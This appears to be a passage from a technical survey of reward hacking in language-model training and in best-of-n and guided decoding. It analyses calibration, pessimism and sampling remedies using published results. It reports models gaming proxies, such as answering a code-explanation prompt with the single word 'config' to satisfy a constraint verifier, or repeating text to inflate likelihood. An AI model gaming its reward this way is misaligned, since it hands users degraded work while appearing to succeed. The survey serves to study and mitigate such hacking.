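Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define a calibrated reward as the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, with ties counting half:

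C(x, y) = P(r(x, z) < r(x, y)) + ½ P(r(x, z) = r(x, y))

Here z is a random response from the reference policy. On every prompt, a value of 0.9 means that the response beats 90% of what the reference policy would write. The value always lies between 0 and 1, and if ties are rare, the reference policy's responses are spread evenly over that range. Multiplying the scores by four, or transforming them in any other way that keeps their order, leaves the value unchanged. PAR also compares responses with the reference policy's, but it averages predicted winning probabilities, which depend on the size of the score gaps.

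Ranks therefore remove the hidden reward scale. Their standard deviation under the reference policy is always about 0.29, so β alone sets the effective temperature. For small β, the optimal policy's average rank, which is its win rate against the reference policy, is about 1 − β, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about log(1/β) − 1. For any prompt and any reward model, β = 0.1 gives a 90% win rate at 1.3 nats, and β = 0.01 gives 99% at 3.6 nats.

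The even spread also protects against rare errors better than a cap does. At the optimum, no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference policy, because there are always other responses ranked just below the top. With β = 0.1, the probability of an error can rise from 10^−12 to only about 10^−11, even if its raw score is a million. A capped reward doesn't guarantee this, because all the ordinary responses may score far below the cap.

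Balashankar and colleagues estimate the ranks from 100 responses per prompt, drawn before training. The estimates for a prompt are all within 0.14 of the true ranks with 95% probability, and this step takes about 29% of the total training time. They trained a PaLM 2 model with PPO and used a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. At equal KL divergence, ranks gave higher win rates than raw rewards and several other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and did about as well as the best alternatives on summarization. GRPO performed similarly, which makes sense because it also puts each prompt's rewards on a common scale.

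These results show better training, but the paper's separate test of reward hacking is less convincing. The researchers added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness data so that reward models would learn to favor the word. They then tested the models on pairs where the worse response began with "Sure". Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. But the paper also proves that converting scores to ranks never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt. Apart from ties, the conversion can't improve accuracy on these pairs, so the gain must come from another difference between the models. The test also didn't include a policy that could exploit the flaw.

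### What a rank discards

Ranking responses discards the size of the reward gaps between them, so trivial differences affect training as much as large ones. GRPO has the same problem when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Ranks also discard absolute quality. If the reference policy answers a dangerous request harmfully every time, its least harmful answer still ranks near 1. Ranks saturate much as PAR's rewards do, because any response that scores higher than all 100 samples gets exactly 1.

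Converting raw reward scores to ranks preserves any errors in their order, so a hack that outscores every honest answer still ranks first. Best-of-n uses only the order, so it selects the same response from ranks as from raw scores.

### Rewards that stay near the reference policy's answers

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference policy's answers to catch responses that a verifier overrates. Its prompts combine a request with constraints a program can check. One prompt was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. A model trained on the verifier's reward answered with the single word "config", which satisfied the constraint.

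Their method, CALIF, measures how likely a response is under the reference policy when the prompt contains only the request, without the constraints. "Config" is an unlikely answer to a request for an explanation. The measure, ℓ, is the average log probability per token. Before training, the researchers draw one reference response to the full prompt and one to the request alone, and calculate ℓ for each. These two values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, mark the ends of an acceptable band. If v is the share of constraints that a response satisfies, its reward is normally as follows:

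| Likelihood of the response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | v |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1, if v is above 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 |

Like a rank, this reference-calibrated reward judges each response against the reference policy's responses to the same request. The upper limit is there because likelihood is itself easy to hack. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded higher likelihood, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

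The five training configurations used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well the responses answered the request. The table gives averages over the five configurations.

| | Constraints satisfied | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Training on the verifier alone is a clear case of hacking because the proxy, constraint satisfaction, rose by 18 points while quality collapsed. CALIF achieved less than half of that gain but preserved quality. In direct comparisons of response quality, CALIF beat verifier-only training 1,065 times, tied 213 times and lost 222 times, a win rate of 78.1% if ties count as half a win. This rate doesn't account for CALIF's lower constraint satisfaction, but CALIF also did better on 41 of 45 measures from three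 broader tests of instruction following.

A higher effective temperature doesn't explain the result. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising β to 0.05 in verifier-only training restored the original quality, but the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, compared with 22.2% before training. CALIF reached 28.8% at about the same quality. Even without a KL penalty, the model trained with CALIF satisfied more constraints than the original and largely preserved quality. The reference policy still influenced that run, since it set the band and scored every response.

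Removing either limit of the band lowered quality, to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper limit. The size of the bonus mattered much less. Quality held up at every value from 0.001 to 1, perhaps partly because GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences.

CALIF works because it adds information that the verifier lacks. But it assumes that the original model answers the request well when there are no constraints, so it suits tasks with narrow verifiers better than tasks the model can't yet do.

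### Fitting weights to trusted answers

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, let a small set of trusted answers decide how much each reward should count. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". With one reference policy and one reward, the pool is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α e^(w r(y))

The weight w sets how strongly the reward counts, and α sharpens or flattens the reference policy. Setting α = 1 and w = 1/β gives the usual tilted policy. A larger pool has more models, each with its own weight. The program approximates the pool with soft best-of-n, using the weighted scores as the reward.

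The researchers sample responses to 200 questions with known answers and fit the weights so that the pool selects correct responses as often as possible. This also corrects for reward scale. If one reward's numbers are four times too large, its best weight is four times smaller, apart from the effect of an optional penalty on large weights.

One experiment used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial reward with a chosen error rate. The reference policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. As the reward got worse, the fitted pool gave it less weight, so the pool's accuracy moved toward the reference policy's instead of dropping with the reward's. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its best weight became negative, because such a reward is useful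 as evidence of which answer is wrong.

The other experiment pooled four small language models on grade-school mathematics. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each question, and all four scored them. The table compares plain sampling, the best version of best-of-n, and picking the answer with the highest SLOP score.

| Model writing the answers | Plain sampling | Best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
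| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP beat best-of-n by 1 to 3 points for the three weaker models and performed about the same as best-of-n for the strongest. When Gemma or Qwen2 generated the answers, Phi-3.5-mini had by far the largest weight. Much of the gain over plain sampling therefore probably came from using a stronger model to score a weaker model's answers.

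These results support fitting weights when trusted answers are available, but they provide little evidence about whether the fitted reward would hold up under optimization. The science questions had at most five options, and the reward's errors occurred at a fixed rate, so a policy had no rare flaw to find. A negative weight is especially fragile because it works only while the reward is wrong in the same way.

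### The trained model's own confidence

The trained model can also be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are correct. A well-calibrated reward doesn't ensure this. Suppose a reward correctly gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, and the reference policy gives both equally often. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the first answer about 3,000 times as often as the second, even though the first has a 30% chance of being wrong.

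Higher accuracy can hide this damage. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that a model's expected calibration error (ECE) may fall during training simply because more of its answers are right. The paper therefore also measures calibration error using only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to cause such damage by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident language. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38), despite the paper's title. Sahoo found that the model often corrected the planted answers before training, and suspects that this resistance limited the effect of the 750 training steps. The paper cites stronger evidence of the damage from earlier work, in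 which models trained with RLHF were worse calibrated than the models they started from.

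## How closely should best-of-n follow the reward?

Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, depends only on the order of the scores. Reward scale therefore has no effect, and n determines how closely the result follows the reward. Drawing more samples helps as long as higher-scoring responses really are better. If the highest scores go to flawed responses, the true reward eventually falls as n increases. Developers can then draw fewer samples, choose less strictly among them, or penalize unfamiliar responses. Each remedy has reduced reward hacking in some experiments, but finding the right setting usually requires measuring the true reward of some responses.

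### How far best-of-n moves from the reference policy

Let u be a response's rank among the reference policy's responses, which are spread evenly between ranks 0 and 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Best-of-n therefore makes a response of rank u about n u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-n returns. The average of log u over those responses is −1/n, so the divergence is

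log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when no two responses have the same reward and each response is so improbable that the model is unlikely to draw it twice. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.008 nats for n = 64 and δ = 0.000001. The formula can be far too high when there are few possible answers. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

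*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds other divergences, including the chi-squared divergence, which is at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2. The table also gives the chance that at least one candidate is of a kind that the reference policy writes 1% of the time.

| n | KL bound (nats) | Chi-squared bound | Average rank of the result | Chance of drawing a 1-in-100 response |
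|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 0.985 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.999 | over 99.9% |

Going from 64 to 1,000 samples less than doubles the KL bound but makes the chi-squared bound 16 times as large. The KL divergence can therefore stay modest even when rare responses become much more likely.

Best-of-n can only return responses that the reference policy could write. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n's ability to find a rare exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws. Suppose the reference policy writes a flawed but top-scoring response once in a million attempts. With n = 1,000, best-of-n returns it for about one prompt in 1,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day would then return about 1,000 such responses a day instead of about one.

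### Why rescaling the reward changes nothing

Multiplying every score by four doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, and neither does adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt or applying any other strictly increasing transformation to a single reward. The log-sigmoid and PAR, which reduced hacking in training, therefore can't change the result of best-of-n unless developers combine several rewards, as Wang and colleagues did.

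Clipping is an exception because it can create ties. If four candidates score 2, 3, 7 and 9, a cap at 5 makes the last two equal. A program that breaks ties at random then picks the candidate that scored 9 only half the time. Rounding can also create ties after a sigmoid, which turns all very high scores into numbers close to 1.

In best-of-n, the sample count controls how closely the output follows the reward, as effective temperature does in training. With n = 9, the average rank is 0.9 and the KL bound is 1.31 nats. A policy trained on ranks with β = 0.1 reaches the same average rank at 1.30 nats. So best-of-n is almost as efficient as the ideal policy for a rank-based reward, whatever the scale of the raw scores.

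### Soft best-of-n

Reward scale matters again if the choice among candidates is random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a method that returns candidate i, with score r_i, with probability

e^(λ r_i) / (e^(λ r_1) + … + e^(λ r_n))

(The paper's own λ is a temperature, the inverse of the λ used here.)

Suppose four candidates have proxy scores of 0, 2, 3 and 4 and true values of 0, 2, 3 and 1.5, so the reward model scores only the last one too high. The table gives each candidate's probability of selection.

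| λ | Score 0 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 17% | 29% | 47% | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 24% | 66% | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 87% | 1.68 |
| Hard maximum | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.50 |

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate is worse here than choosing at random. A moderate λ avoids the worst candidate without relying entirely on the overrated one. The best setting, about 0.65, gives 1.93. No setting comes close to 3, the value of the best candidate, because soft selection can't correct errors in the ranking, and the overrated candidate is always at least as likely to be chosen as any other.

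If a developer chose λ = 0.5 and someone then multiplied the scores by four, this would have the same effect as raising λ to 2. The expected true value would fall from 1.92 to 1.68, while ordinary best-of-n would still give 1.50.

With λ fixed, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy with β = 1/λ as n grows. The KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n and, for rewards between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. With λ = 2, 14 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats. If the rewards are four times as large, the same guarantee takes about 7,400 samples. Using fewer samples still limits the damage, because no response can become more than n times as likely as before, however large λ is.

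Softening is most useful with a poor reward model. In the experiments in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), ordinary best-of-n could over-optimize a weak reward model, and soft selection helped reduce this. The paper also proves a tighter limit on the loss of true reward for soft selection when the reward model is prone to over-optimization, though a tighter limit doesn't guarantee a better result.

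### When does another sample stop helping?

With unlimited samples, best-of-n always returns the responses that the reward model ranks highest. The final true reward therefore depends only on the very top of the ranking, while the effect of the first few extra samples depends on all of it. That allows four patterns, which Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, name as follows:

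| Pattern | True reward at first | True reward later |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls |

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They assume that the true reward is bounded, that no two responses have the same proxy score, and that the proxy scores have been converted to ranks. Stronger selection must also shift probability steadily toward higher ranks, as best-of-n does. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but hacking is only one of the four patterns it allows, and with a good enough reward model the true reward never falls.

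The theorem is also too broad as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses with proxy ranks between 0.50 and 0.80 or in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of 0.31 at n = 1, 0.42 at n = 3, 0.18 at n = 15 and 0.99 at n = 500. The average changes direction twice, although every assumption of the theorem holds. The proof wrongly treats a function that changes with n as fixed. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank rises. That may often be a reasonable assumption, but developers would need to measure the true reward to check it.

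For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. A second sample helps if a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many samples, the winner is the group with more extreme high scores. If both groups have normally distributed scores, hacking occurs when correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. The best incorrect response catches up at roughly

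n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct responses, and μ_w and σ_w are those for wrong ones. Multiplying the scores by four doesn't change n*, but small differences in spread change it enormously. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, n* is about 23 when σ_w is 1.4, about 260 when it is 1.3, and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. A safe sample count for one reward model or type of problem may be far too high for another.

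Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, using six reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, a combination that leads to hacking. They then tested a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops sampling if the number of samples has passed n*. With a reward model especially prone to hacking, the rule improved accuracy and saved samples on the datasets where hacking occurred, but it didn't improve accuracy on the others. The rule depends on correct answers scoring higher on average, so it could mislead on problems where the reward model systematically scores wrong answers higher.

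### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Ordinary best-of-n can only change in whole steps, and soft best-of-n has two settings to tune. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one continuous setting, μ. For each prompt, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one response, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. A response of rank u becomes (μu + 1) e^(μ(u − 1)) times as likely as before.

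Best-of-Poisson is very close to the tilted policy for a reward equal to the rank. At the same average rank, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by less than 0.007 nats. Developers could therefore use Best-of-Poisson to preview the effect of different KL coefficients without training a new model for each. But the match holds only for a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't predict the result of training on raw scores. Best-of-Poisson is also only slightly more efficient than ordinary best-of-n, which is already within about 0.02 nats of the ideal.

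HedgeTune, from the same paper, chooses the setting for any of these three methods. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, converts the proxy rewards to ranks, and looks for the point where stronger selection stops raising the true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is where the proxy and true rewards are no longer correlated among the responses it returns. At smaller λ, responses with higher proxy rewards still tend to have higher true rewards, so increasing λ helps. In the example with four candidates, the correlation reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.65.

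HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The accuracy of that judge or model then limits the result. HedgeTune also relies on the true reward having a single turning point. In the example that changes direction twice, it could settle on the peak near n = 3 or even the low point near n = 15. Using the same labels to estimate the true reward over a wide range of n would avoid this mistake.

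One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt. The proxy equaled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the researchers reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. A larger reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxies were reward models with 44 million parameters, some trained on comparisons with a quarter of the labels wrong. When hacking occurred, tuning each method kept the true reward at its peak instead of letting it fall. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was 0, which ignores the proxy. As with PAR in training, the benefit came mostly from avoiding the decline rather than reaching a much higher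 peak.

### Pessimism about high scores

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline at large n in terms of average error. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses from the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the amount by which best-of-n falls short of a good target policy is at most about

C/n + ε√n

ignoring constants and a logarithm. C measures how much more often the target policy gives its responses than the reference policy does. The first term shrinks as n grows because the candidates are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-n increasingly selects responses that the reward model overrates.

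The square root comes from the chi-squared divergence. The average error on the responses that best-of-n returns is at most ε√(1 + χ²), or about ε√(n/2). With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.08 for n = 4 and 0.28 for n = 64. For n = 1,000 it is above 1, which is no guarantee at all for a reward between 0 and 1. These are worst cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems best-of-n does get worse at about this rate. They also show that even the ideal n can leave a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible guarantee is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

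Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies a chi-squared penalty when selecting a response. With coefficient β, it multiplies each response's reference probability by

max(0, (r − t) / β)

where r is the proxy reward and t is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The factor rises in a straight line above the threshold, whereas the tilted policy's factor rises exponentially. The program estimates t from the samples, then goes through the candidates in turn. It accepts each one with a probability proportional to this factor and returns the first it accepts.

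Drawing more samples doesn't make this method optimize the reward more strongly. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as before, regardless of n. Once the program has accepted a response, the remaining candidates have no effect. In best-of-n, n controls both the computing budget and the strength of optimization, whereas here β alone controls the strength of optimization.

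Reward scale matters in this method, as it does in soft best-of-n. If the four candidates with scores of 0, 2, 3 and 4 make up the whole reference policy and β = 1, the threshold is 1.67 and the selection probabilities are 0, 8%, 33% and 58%. The expected true value is 2.04, higher than soft best-of-n achieves at any λ. Multiplying the scores by four while leaving β unchanged makes the method always pick the overrated candidate, and the expected true value falls to 1.5.

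Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the pessimistic method on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU). They gave both methods up to 8,192 samples and used the best β for the pessimistic method. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations of reward model and test, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n lowered the original model's accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%.

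The comparison favors the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned its β but fixed n at a very high value for best-of-n. According to their theory, best-of-n with a well-chosen n should work nearly as well when answers are simply right or wrong. The ideal β depends on the reward model's error and the coverage C, and developers usually know neither.

### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the chi-squared method overly conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses, including genuinely better ones, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They add that it seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Adam Block worked on both papers, so he is partly criticizing his own earlier method.

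Their method, caution, estimates how unfamiliar each response is. The researchers train a small network on typical responses to predict the values in a hidden layer of the reward model. The network predicts badly on unusual responses. The method subtracts a multiple of the network's squared error from each response's reward, then returns the response with the highest adjusted score. Caution reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict.

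The method subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the reward's scale affects the balance between them. Yu and colleagues handle this by standardizing both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without that step, multiplying the rewards by four would make the penalty a quarter as strong relative to the rewards.

They tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 and the reasoning benchmark BigBench-Hard test how well it works on other tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

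| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Unfamiliarity penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Caution (both) | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, which few other remedies have done. Its accuracy still fell 1.5 points from the peak, according to the paper's table, although the text describes it as rising steadily with n. On the other two benchmarks, adding the reward model to the penalty led to worse choices than using the penalty alone. The main results don't include the chi-squared method, so they can't be used to judge whether it is better than caution.

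Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from the paper, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format above a short, correct one that followed it, and caution reversed the ranking. Typical responses follow the format, so a penalty on unfamiliar responses favors correctly formatted answers. The method also assumes that typical responses are trustworthy. It would miss flaws that the model often produces, and it could reject a correct solution for being unusual.

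### A test on simulated robots

A robot that uses best-of-n selects again every few moments, so a verifier's errors can affect many actions in a row. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. At each decision, the robot's model used camera images and written instructions to propose up to 75 short action sequences. A verifier simulated the next five steps of each and scored them, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, then selected again.

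The 60 test cases included handing over objects, avoiding obstacles and staying clear of simulated human hands. The researchers ran each case ten times at each setting. They introduced controlled errors into the verifier, either by adding about 10 centimeters of noise to predicted object positions or by making its simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They did not change the robot's actual environment.

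On average, best-of-n still helped. Raising n from 1 to 75 increased the robot's rate of safe completion (finishing the task without breaking a safety rule) from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed verifiers and to 49.8% with a perfect one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifiers and to 4.5% with the perfect one. The verifiers' errors therefore eliminated about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

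Performance on some groups of tasks got worse at large n. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with a verifier whose simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the researchers extended this test to 18 runs per case, safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. But they had chosen this group after seeing the results. The average predicted reward in this group also fell, so the decline isn't a clear case of the true reward falling while the proxy rose.

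A frying-pan task fits that description better. With noisy positions, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between n = 5 and n = 75, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy verifier, but always did with a perfect one.

Filtering out actions that the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve the problem. In a test of such a filter on saved decisions from the noisy-position runs, the number of chosen actions that passed the filter but broke a rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that were left out of the 5-candidate count because none of their candidates passed. Still, a larger pool is more likely to include an unsafe action that the verifier predicts to be safe.

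Khattar and colleagues then tried soft best-of-n with n = 75. They first divided the scores by their typical spread within a decision, which was nearly five times as large with noisy positions as with the over-responsive arm. Without this step, the same λ would have made the choice much sharper in one condition than in the other. The table compares the hard maximum with the setting they highlight for each type of error.

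| Verifier error | Safe completion, hard → soft | Violations, hard → soft | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% | 8 |

The gains are modest. With 600 runs per setting, an increase of 4.4 points is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent, and the researchers chose these settings after seeing the results. In two conditions, soft selection with a flawed verifier had a higher safe completion rate than the hard maximum with a perfect one. If that isn't chance, softening must do more than offset the verifier's errors. A likely reason is that even the perfect verifier looks only five steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task safely.

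The last remedy was to refit the weights on safety and progress, as SLOP does for language models. In the human-safety group that had declined, safe completion at n = 75 reached 86% with the fitted weights, compared with 68% for soft selection with the original weights. Across all test cases outside the fitting set, the fitted weights raised safe completion slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%, when the simulated arm responded too strongly. When the arm responded too weakly, the fitted weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. The new weights also changed how sharply selection followed the scores, so these results don't isolate the effect of rebalancing safety and progress.

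With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%, even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same cases. The procedure maximized an average that combined safety and progress, and because the noise made predicted violations unreliable, ignoring the safety score gave the highest average.

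## How much weight should the reward get in guided decoding?

Guided decoding applies the reward while the model is still writing, often at every token, whereas best-of-n applies it only to complete responses. No single weight suits every case, because the effect depends on the reward scale, the length of the response and how the scorer treats unfinished text. In several experiments, a modest weight improved the output but a much larger one ruined it. In one of them, the proxy reward stayed high even though the output was ruined.

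### The rule for one token

Suppose a model has written part of a response and is about to choose the next token. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value V(z) of a candidate token z as the average final reward if the program adds z and the reference policy then finishes the response. They look for the next-token probabilities π that maximize

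λ × average V(z) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the RLHF objective for a single token, with V as the reward and 1/λ as β. (The full version also subtracts the value of the text so far, which is the same for every candidate.) The solution is therefore a tilted policy over tokens:

π(z) ∝ π_ref(z) e^(λV(z))

The program adds λV(z) to each candidate's log probability, turns the results back into probabilities, draws a token and repeats. At λ = 0 the reward has no effect, and a larger λ makes guidance stronger.

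For example, two candidates might have reference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and values of 0.4 and 0.9. With λ = 2, their probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54. Multiplying the rewards by four has the same effect as raising λ to 8, which changes the probabilities to 0.04 and 0.96.

Some papers on guided decoding call the reward weight β, so a larger β means stronger guidance, the opposite of its effect as a KL coefficient. Here λ always stands for the reward weight.

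### Scoring an unfinished response

Mudgal and colleagues train a separate value model to estimate V. In one version, the reference policy generates complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the value model learns to predict the final score from each earlier point in the text.

Some earlier methods, such as ARGS, skip this step and score the unfinished text with a reward model trained only on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the resulting scores can be arbitrary. A complete response's score can be written as a sum of contributions from its tokens, and training constrains the sum but not how it divides among them. One reward model that fits the data perfectly could give every fragment a score of 0 and add the whole reward at the last token, so guidance would do nothing until then. Another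 could give fragments scores in the hundreds that cancel out by the end, so with the same λ the reward would overwhelm the language model. Normalizing the scores of complete responses doesn't fix this, because it leaves the scale on fragments undetermined.

Real reward models generalize to some extent, but in a small test, an ordinary reward model often disagreed with two people about which of two partial summaries was more promising. It agreed with them 50% of the time after a quarter of the text, 43% after half and 50% after three-quarters, compared with 80% for complete summaries. These figures are very rough because there were only about ten pairs at each length.

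Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on fragments of responses, giving each fragment the "preferred" or "rejected" label of its full response. On Reddit summaries, this raised the average reward from 1.57 under ARGS to 2.06 when both methods always took the highest-scoring token. *GenARM* (2024) uses the same kind of comparisons to train a model that predicts a reward for each next token.

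Even a well-trained value model's scores depend on what counts as a good fragment. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one opening leads equally often to responses with rewards of 6 and −6, while another always leads to a response with a reward of 4. Controlled Decoding scores each opening by its average reward, so it ranks the second opening higher, although the best response begins with the first. The paper's method scores each opening by the best response that could follow from it.

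Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show that neither definition gives the tilted policy for whole responses. That requires a soft value:

(1/λ) log(average of e^(λr))

where r is the final reward and the average is over the reference policy's endings. In the example, the first opening has a soft value of 1.7 at λ = 0.1 and 5.3 at λ = 1. The soft value is close to the average when λ is small and close to the maximum when λ is large. It is optimal for the proxy reward, which doesn't make it safer. If the 6 is a scoring error, a soft value at high λ steers the model toward that error, and so does a value based on the best ending. The plain average happens to avoid it.

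### How small shifts add up

Suppose a response contains 200 points where the reference policy is equally likely to choose a flattering or a plain word. A poor scorer gives any text, finished or not, 0.2 if the latest of these words is flattering and 0 if it is plain. With λ = 1, guidance raises the chance of the flattering word from 50% to 55% at each point. These small increases compound over the response, multiplying the odds of an entirely flattering response against an entirely plain one by e^40, or about 2 × 10^17.

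Soft best-of-n instead chooses once among complete responses, so with the same scorer and λ it would compare only their final scores. It would favor a response by a factor of about 1.22 if the last such word was flattering, and the other 199 words would make no difference.

Multiplying the scores by four makes the accumulation much worse. The average number of flattering words rises from 110 to 138, and the KL divergence over the whole response from about 1 nat to 15. Best-of-n would need about 7 million candidates to move that far from the reference policy.

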